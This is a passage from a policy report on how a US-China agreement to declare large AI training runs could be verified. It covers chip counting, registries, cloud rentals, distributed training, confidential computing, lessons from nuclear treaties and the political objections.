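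Estimates of the total computing power available to China are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented from Western companies. A day later, ChinaTalk published a colleague's estimate that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million. The second estimate gives the first only limited support, because the colleague described the method as less precise and dependent on guesswork.

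An agreement would change the conditions behind these numbers. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to help Americans count them. A government that had promised to declare its chips would at least have to provide a figure that others could check. But if it cheated, it could hide chips with the help of its customs officers and intelligence services, which smugglers do not control.

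### What a 3 percent error can hide

Whether a miscount matters depends on how many chips a forbidden training run needs. The calculation is:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second on each chip × seconds)

Suppose an agreement bans runs of 10²⁶ operations and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. One chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so finishing a banned run in that time takes about 32,000 chips. If a country has one million chips, inspectors who undercount them by just over 3 percent could miss enough for the whole run.

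The tolerable error shrinks with the size of the run.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of one million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.3 percent |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 3.2 percent |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 32 percent |

A cheater willing to take a full year could complete the run of 10²⁶ operations with fewer chips, about 8,000. If each run took 90 days, Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for 9 such runs at once, and its high estimate for about 50.

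Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, while some plutonium sticks to the pipes of the plants that process it. Inspectors could count every chip in a room correctly, so errors would come from rooms they never entered, a wrong initial count of a country's chips, or working chips that the owner had declared broken.

The forbidden run could also use chips that the inspectors had counted. One million chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the run needs about 69 million of them. If the owner can explain only 95 percent of the hours, the remaining 108 million are enough for the run. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that too few hours remain for a violation. Inspectors could check the register by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides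 trust.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give each chip an identity when it left the factory and record every later owner and site. If 1,000 servers disappeared between a warehouse and a data center, the registry would show who had them last. It would also give inspectors an expected total to compare with their count. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest that serial numbers on labels would not be enough, so inspectors would need a way to verify the identity of the chip itself.

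Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometers away. The owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant, but could not make the signal travel faster.

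Replicas in a warehouse would fail this test because they could not reply. The test would also disclose only a general location, which eases the tradeoff between transparency and security. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device reply in its place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this. A chip that doesn't reply may be hidden, broken or switched off, so someone would still have to check in person.

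The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks on chips to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's hardware. Inspectors could start sooner by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Public data illustrate how hard a search would be. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had mapped 86 sites from satellite images and building permits, and these held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence services can presumably find more, but many of the remaining sites are probably smaller and look like ordinary computer centers.

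### Renting chips abroad

A registry and a location check would show where a chip is but not who is using it. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese companies can legally rent chips they are not allowed to buy, including chips in U.S. data centers.

Tan reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips. If a B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Tencent's rented chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 77 days. INF Tech's chips would need well over a year, which fits Tan's view that they are more useful for fine-tuning a leading model than for training a new one.

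Customers sometimes travel to where the chips are. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, planning to build models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was looking into the report. In such a case, every chip stays at its registered address, and only the model weights leave the country.

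The rental market is large enough to hide many training runs. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need less than 0.4 percent of those 9 million.

Cloud providers are the obvious source of information about who is using rented chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and providers confirm that they have done so before giving them access to the chips. This resembles the checks that banks make on their customers. It would work well for a developer that rents all its chips from one company under its own name.

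It would work less well for a customer who wanted to hide. Tan notes that companies can conceal their owners and divide their work among several data centers. If three providers each rented out 11,000 chips, together they would supply enough for the run, but no single provider would see that. To detect this, they would probably have to share records with one another or with a common inspectorate. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers compute, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

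American legislators have proposed some of the necessary powers. By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote use of chips as it controls chip exports. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Tan points out that a ban on rentals could also deprive American intelligence agencies of a view of Chinese developers' work. It might push customers toward Chinese chips, which would be harder for the United States to track.

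An international agreement would also have to settle who declares a run on rented chips. In a deal like Tencent's, the developer is Chinese, the provider is Japanese, and the data center could be in a third country. If the agreement left this open, each government could assume that another would declare the run.

### Training over several sites

A developer does not need all its chips in one building. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centers. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. Neither example shows that a cheater could secretly train a leading model on scattered chips, because Google's data centers had fast private connections and Prime Intellect's run used only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶.

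The difficulty is that groups of chips must keep exchanging the adjustments they make to the model during training, and slow connections leave them idle. Researchers have reduced how often the groups must communicate, usually with some loss of efficiency.

Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large data centers if no agreement limits them, but they expect cheaters to spread their work out. They give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which could take part in a larger run. Seven such sites could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the connections between them did not slow the work. Inspectors who visited only data centers with more than 10,000 chips would miss all seven.

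One proposed remedy is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger exchanges of data that training usually requires. Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the equipment, without reading any code. The limit would have to become stricter as developers found ways to train with less communication, and it would apply only to sites that inspectors knew about.

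Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. For known chips, they would combine security features on the chip with devices that record network traffic or power use. They acknowledge that a state would also have to rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. Monitoring known chips cannot do that, so inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

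### The narrow top of the industry

The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated than their use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. These chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI tracks along with the silicon wafers. An inspectorate could compare the three supplies to detect underreporting, because a factory that reported too few finished chips would have to explain where the remaining wafers and memory went.

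Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Few others can afford the largest training runs. The chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities cost about $30,000 each, so 32,000 of them would cost nearly $1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

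Renting lowers that barrier. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $140 million. Chip owners and chip users are also different groups. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Monitoring the five largest owners would still leave 29 percent of the chips unmonitored, or nearly 6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

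Factory records would be most useful for new chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If that continues, a registry that started today would cover about half of all the capacity ever sold after nine months and seven-eighths after 27 months. But many of the older chips would keep working for years.

A system built around TSMC would also miss chips made in China. Their output is small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. But even one percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough for six runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. China would have to let inspectors check its factories as well, or other countries would have to trust its figures.

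Concentration therefore helps most with agreements on very large runs, new data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips, or future sales of advanced chips. In a country with a million chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would need almost a third of them, so inspectors could tolerate a fairly inaccurate count. The agreement would still need cooperation from the countries that host rented chips.

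Verifying a ban on training runs of 10²⁵ operations would require a nearly complete count of chips, including those at universities and small cloud companies. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may require so few chips that limits on them would also need such a count. Supply chain records would help even less with a ban on adapting open-weight models or on particular military uses, because a violator may need only a single server, which they could have bought legally years before the agreement.

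## All the features together: a US-China agreement to declare large training runs

Counting chips helps most with agreements on very large training runs. Daley uses a hypothetical agreement of this kind between the United States and China to work out how the difficulties of verifying AI affect each other. Each country would have to declare in advance every training run above a set number of operations on certain kinds of chips, and let the other monitor it. Daley gives no figure for the threshold, but if it were 10²⁶ operations, about 32,000 chips could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

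Under this agreement, each country would know when the other had started a large run and could prepare, but both could still build stronger models. Daley thinks both governments might want this if they expect the competition to continue, if neither believes that a short lead would become permanent, and if being surprised would harm them more than secrecy would help them. If a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the country in front has no reason to take part.

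Other proposals would require much more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, so that nobody develops superintelligent AI before it is safe. A country that kept to those limits could fall far behind one that cheated. Under Daley's agreement, a country that complied would still be developing its own models, so another country's undeclared run would harm it less. By Nitze's standard, Daley's agreement therefore requires less certainty that the other side is complying.

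The agreement would also avoid several of the difficulties of verifying AI. Monitors would not have to work out what a model can do, or whether it is meant for a hospital or an army, because the rule covers every run above the threshold. They would watch the run before it produced finished weights that could be copied. But they would still have to find the chips and trust records that the other side produces, and the two countries would have to adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

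### What monitors would need to know

In Daley's design, each country's laws would require its AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. Other countries would also have to cooperate, since they host chips that American and Chinese companies rent.

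Almost everything the secretariat needed would also be useful to a spy.

| What the secretariat needs to know | Who could provide it | What else it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are, and where | Chip makers and data center owners | How fast the country could mobilize computing power in a crisis |
| How the chips are connected | Data center owners | Where the bottlenecks are |
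| How busy the chips are | Data center owners and cloud providers | How often equipment fails, and when a laboratory runs experiments |
| Who is using them | Cloud providers | Which sites do intelligence or military work |
| What a large job computes | AI laboratories | How a leading company trains its models |

Even summary figures can reveal more than their owner intends. A year of weekly totals may show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers, the totals may also show when the next model is due. The other side can store the figures and study them later with better AI, so a government has to guess what future systems could infer from the records it hands over today.

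Daley therefore wants monitoring to have a property called "filterability". The equipment and the institution around it should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore everything else would not be enough. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that anyone could do this for large AI clusters against a hostile state.

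### Whether the warning would come in time

Suppose data centers report once a month, and a country starts an undeclared 90-day run on the first day of a reporting period. The secretariat gets the first report on day 30 and takes ten days to find a discrepancy. If the governments then argue for 30 days about a visit, the inspectors arrive on day 70. If the host stalls for three more weeks, they arrive on day 91, the day after the run ends, and someone may already have copied the weights.

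A cheater could also use 96,000 chips instead of 32,000. The same run would then take 30 days and end before the first report, although that many chips would be harder to hide.

Daley concludes that checks must be continuous, or at least happen during training, and that the agreement needs a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run. The parties should also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. The first penalties might be closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. With automatic daily reports, the secretariat could notice the discrepancy in the first week, but it would also receive about 30 times as many data points about the other country's work.

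### How fear of spying and doubt feed each other

Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose Beijing fears that hourly records of chip use would expose military projects, so it offers only monthly totals, which leave 5 percent of the country's chip-hours unexplained. If China has a million chips, those chip-hours are more than enough for the forbidden run.

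Opponents of the agreement in Washington can now correctly say that the monthly totals could hide a violation, and they demand the hourly records. Beijing sees this as confirmation that the Americans want to spy and becomes more cautious about what it provides. The roles could just as easily be reversed.

Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder. An AI system that can find a hidden training run in a data center's power use may also find military secrets in the same data. The inspected country will assume the worst about what the new system can extract, and may offer less than before.

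The argument for this loop rests on arms control history and on what AI can infer, and no AI negotiation has tested it yet. The loop does not have to continue forever. When the Soviet Union objected to the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the two governments changed the equipment and how inspectors operated it, and the inspections went ahead. But those inspectors wanted to know a missile's length and diameter, which are easier to separate from other secrets than a data center's workload is.

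### Three inspections or seven

A government will stop asking for more access only when it decides it has enough. If a monitoring system has a 50 percent chance each month of detecting an undeclared run, and the months are independent, its chance of detecting a three-month run is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Raising the monthly chance to 80 percent gives 99.2 percent. Engineers may be able to estimate these figures, but they cannot say whether 87.5 percent is adequate or how many secrets a country should reveal to improve it.

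The 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three or seven inspections a year was similar. Suppose seismographs had recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a nuclear test. Three inspections chosen at random would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 percent chance. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first, but there was no seismological reason why seven inspections would be enough and three too few. Each additional inspection would have given Washington more assurance but also given Moscow more reason to fear espionage.

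Daley notes that the two sides disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording, as well as about the number. Still, two governments with access to much the same science had chosen different numbers.

The two governments would have to agree on many thresholds and rules, including how large an undeclared training run the system must detect, how quickly it must do so, and how to add up a run spread over several sites. Some objections to these terms would identify real defects, and others would come from people who opposed any agreement, as in the debate over muffled nuclear tests.

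Daley suggests testing the doubts as carefully as the equipment. Both sides would agree in advance on what kind of cheater to assume, disclose who funded the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted could keep the details secret so that they didn't help cheaters. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it.

### Why some experts are more hopeful

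The optimists base their case on the fact that compute is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for verifying AI through its chips: advanced AI requires them, large clusters are detectable, their capacity is measurable, governments can withhold chips (unlike data and algorithms), and few companies make or own large numbers of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs a large cluster, although the resulting model can be copied onto a pocket-sized drive.

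Inspections could still do harm despite these properties. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe expected AI agreements to fail because inspectors would see too much, and the chips in a large cluster may do military work as well as run a search engine. Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider technology that lets a state prove one fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether such technology can work between hostile states.

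### The Oxford scheme for data centers

Harack and colleagues designed their scheme around four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can split a large training run over many small data centers and lose little efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve fast, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

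The first two correspond to diffuse development and rapid change, and the other two make the tradeoff between transparency and security as severe as possible. If the scheme works under all four, it should also work in easier conditions.

In rough outline, before a large declared run, experts from both countries would inspect the data center's hardware, and cameras and other sensors would then monitor it for changes. During the run, special equipment would produce hashes of the code, the data and the intermediate results, which the other country would receive. The hashes reveal almost nothing by themselves, but they commit the laboratory to one account of the run.

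Later, the laboratory takes the actual records to a second, neutral data center, which the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there recalculate the hashes. If these match the earlier ones, the records are genuine, and a program that both sides have read checks them against the rules. Both countries learn the result, and the facility deletes the records. For Daley's agreement, the program would mainly have to add up operations and look for pieces of an undeclared run among the other jobs.

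The program would not need to examine every job. Suppose a cheater divides a forbidden run into 1,000 small jobs and the program examines a random 1 percent of all jobs. The chance that it examines none of the 1,000 is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 23,000. But if the jobs are so well disguised that the program recognizes only one in ten of those it examines, the chance of missing them all rises to about 37 percent.

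The checks can take place before, during or after training. Before training, the chips could stay locked until the program has approved the laboratory's training plan, which suits an agreement based on advance declarations. Checks during training could stop a run that departs from its plan, but they have to be fast and may slow the training down. Checks after training can be thorough but may come too late to prevent anything. Countries might still prefer late checks, because old records are less sensitive.

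Human inspectors would do only part of the inspecting, because they could not repeatedly examine millions of chips. Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check each site at the start, supervise repairs and make random visits.

Armies would object to any system that revealed the location of their chips to a rival. For them, the Oxford study suggests building small data centers inside shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location, from which it would keep sending evidence about its work. Harack and colleagues call this highly speculative. A rival might, for example, locate the containers by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing when each container's sensors reacted.

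### "No" today and "yes" after five years

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense work. The five years begin only when governments begin that effort.

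The favorable verdict also depends on a neutral data center that does not exist. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one secure enough for such work, and that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Each country might insist on the right to erase all the facility's memory if it suspected an attack. The host country could also seize the data center.

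The scheme is also limited to work inside inspected sites. When a model uses outside tools such as the internet, information can enter and leave in ways the records may not capture. Inspectors still have to rule out undeclared data centers, for which Harack and colleagues rely partly on satellites and intelligence services.

### Confidential computing and devices around the chip

Either the chips or equipment around them can produce the hashes. The main technology for doing this on the chip is confidential computing, the protected processing that inspectors could also use to test a model without seeing its weights. Baker and colleagues explain that the chip signs each result with a secret key, which shows that the result came from the program both sides approved.

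A related feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software. If the owner cannot switch off secure boot without leaving traces, that software can make the chip record the computations it runs.

Several chip companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run safety tests confidentially. The pilot is good evidence that the method works when the parties cooperate, but not that it would withstand a government attacking its own chips.

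Better-protected chips would raise another problem, because each country would have to trust the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could suspect a hidden back door.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms outside the chip avoid some of this. A device in the network could hash the data passing between groups of chips, or a sealed meter could record their power use. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory that both could watch. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to design and install, although much about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale is unknown. The UN board says that power meters and similar devices cannot show what a chip is calculating.

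The board's experts' forecasts for such hardware ranged from two years to never, so an average would mean little. Governments would do better to fund trials before relying on the hardware. The trials would be cheap if they cost tens of millions of dollars, as the optimists estimate.

### Six layers of evidence

Because any of these tools may fail, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and arrived at six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

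| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Make chips record their own work for confidential checks | Attackers or manufacturers may undermine them |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that the declared work explains the total activity | Needs new methods and trusted computers for the analysis |
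| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other side's help | Hard for third parties to verify |

At each layer, inspectors have to determine whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known chips did any other large jobs, and whether there are large collections of undeclared chips. A cheater will exploit the weakest of these checks, so a nearly perfect check of declared runs achieves little if hidden data centers are easy to build.

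A cheater could also combine small violations, such as by getting half of the 32,000 chips from a hidden warehouse and the other half from unexplained hours at declared sites. If inspectors ignored anything below 32,000 in either place, they would miss the run. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of violation at about half the total.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could introduce them first. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. With 20 people, the chance is about 18 percent. These figures assume people decide independently, which they may not do in a country that punishes informers. Harack and colleagues trust this kind of evidence less, because a government that planned to cheat could choose loyal staff and keep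 everyone else away from inspectors.

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include detecting code that imitates a declared job and predicting how much power a job should use. They also doubt that any system could hold back a particular capability forever, since chips will become more numerous and training more efficient. The inspections would give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before others could build such models.

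The evidence will sometimes be ambiguous. Inspectors could then first ask for an explanation, next investigate one site, then apply stricter checks there, and finally demand that the site pause work. Each step would take time, and a 90-day training run leaves little time for them.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties carried out inspections in 95 percent of cases, and inspectors from an institution did so in 4.9 percent. In treaties among many countries, the institutional share was 47.4 percent. Daley's jointly governed secretariat would therefore be unusual for an agreement between two countries, though less so if the countries that host rented chips also joined.

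Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. Constant remote monitoring suits training runs because they leave little time to arrange visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent network that would watch power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits when something looked wrong.

They would also let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically. Governments have tended not to demand inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector, and here both parties are great powers. But an automatic trigger takes a political decision away from governments, and Washington and Beijing may both be unwilling to give it up.

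All ten clauses in the database that forbade interference with national technical means, and all seven that banned concealment, came from treaties between two countries. The United States and China could copy them, for instance by promising not to hide data centers from satellites. The database records what treaties provided for but not how well those provisions worked, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting whether it will succeed.

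Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. But earlier IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that checked only declared data centers would have the same weakness.

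The good record is based on few attempts and leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. Baker's more useful finding may be that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones, and they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker argues that with enough preparation, particularly secure ways to inspect chips, the problems of verifying large-scale AI training would become comparable to those that nuclear negotiators had managed.

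### The political objections

Some people with experience of nuclear weapons consider technology a secondary problem. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that the available tools limited nuclear verification, but that domestic and international politics were the main obstacles. They expect the same for AI.

They also warn against mixing two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programs remain civilian, while arms control verification lets governments judge whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Daley's agreement would need both, because the secretariat would collect evidence about private laboratories and two governments would then have to accuse or trust each other. Panda and McKeon advise governments not to plan around the worst case, and to do the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely.

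Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China wants it because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They expect courts to make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that there is nothing useful to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see.

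This last point is a strong objection to rules on how people use models, but Daley's agreement does not require anyone to know how models are used. Dodge and Hochberg also say that inspections cannot cover computing time. Yet they prefer strict export controls on chips and on cloud access to them, which require much of the same tracking without China's cooperation. They acknowledge that the current controls leak.

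Their argument about delay applies better to a cap on AI than to an agreement that only requires declarations, which would let the United States keep training at full speed. Their claim about China's intentions rests largely on its conduct in trade agreements, and a government that shared their suspicion could just as well conclude that it needed good verification. The objection that the two legal systems differ is harder to answer. An American engineer could probably report a violation more safely than a Chinese engineer could, so whistleblower programs would expose more on the American side.

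Another difficulty is enforcement. In the history they cite, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, and perfect monitoring would not have changed that. Harack and colleagues accept that an agreement needs enforcement as well as verification, and Daley wants the penalties agreed in advance, but governments must still be willing to impose them.

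According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026), talks on AI safety were one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society expects worries about intent, access, verification and security to make the talks fragile. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged both countries to use a meeting planned for September to gain time for controlling AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw signs that the two sides were coming to agree that AI safety is important. Agreement about the danger gives the two governments a reason to negotiate, but neither can tell from it how much inspection the other would accept.

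Researchers have gone further than officials. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They describe three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.
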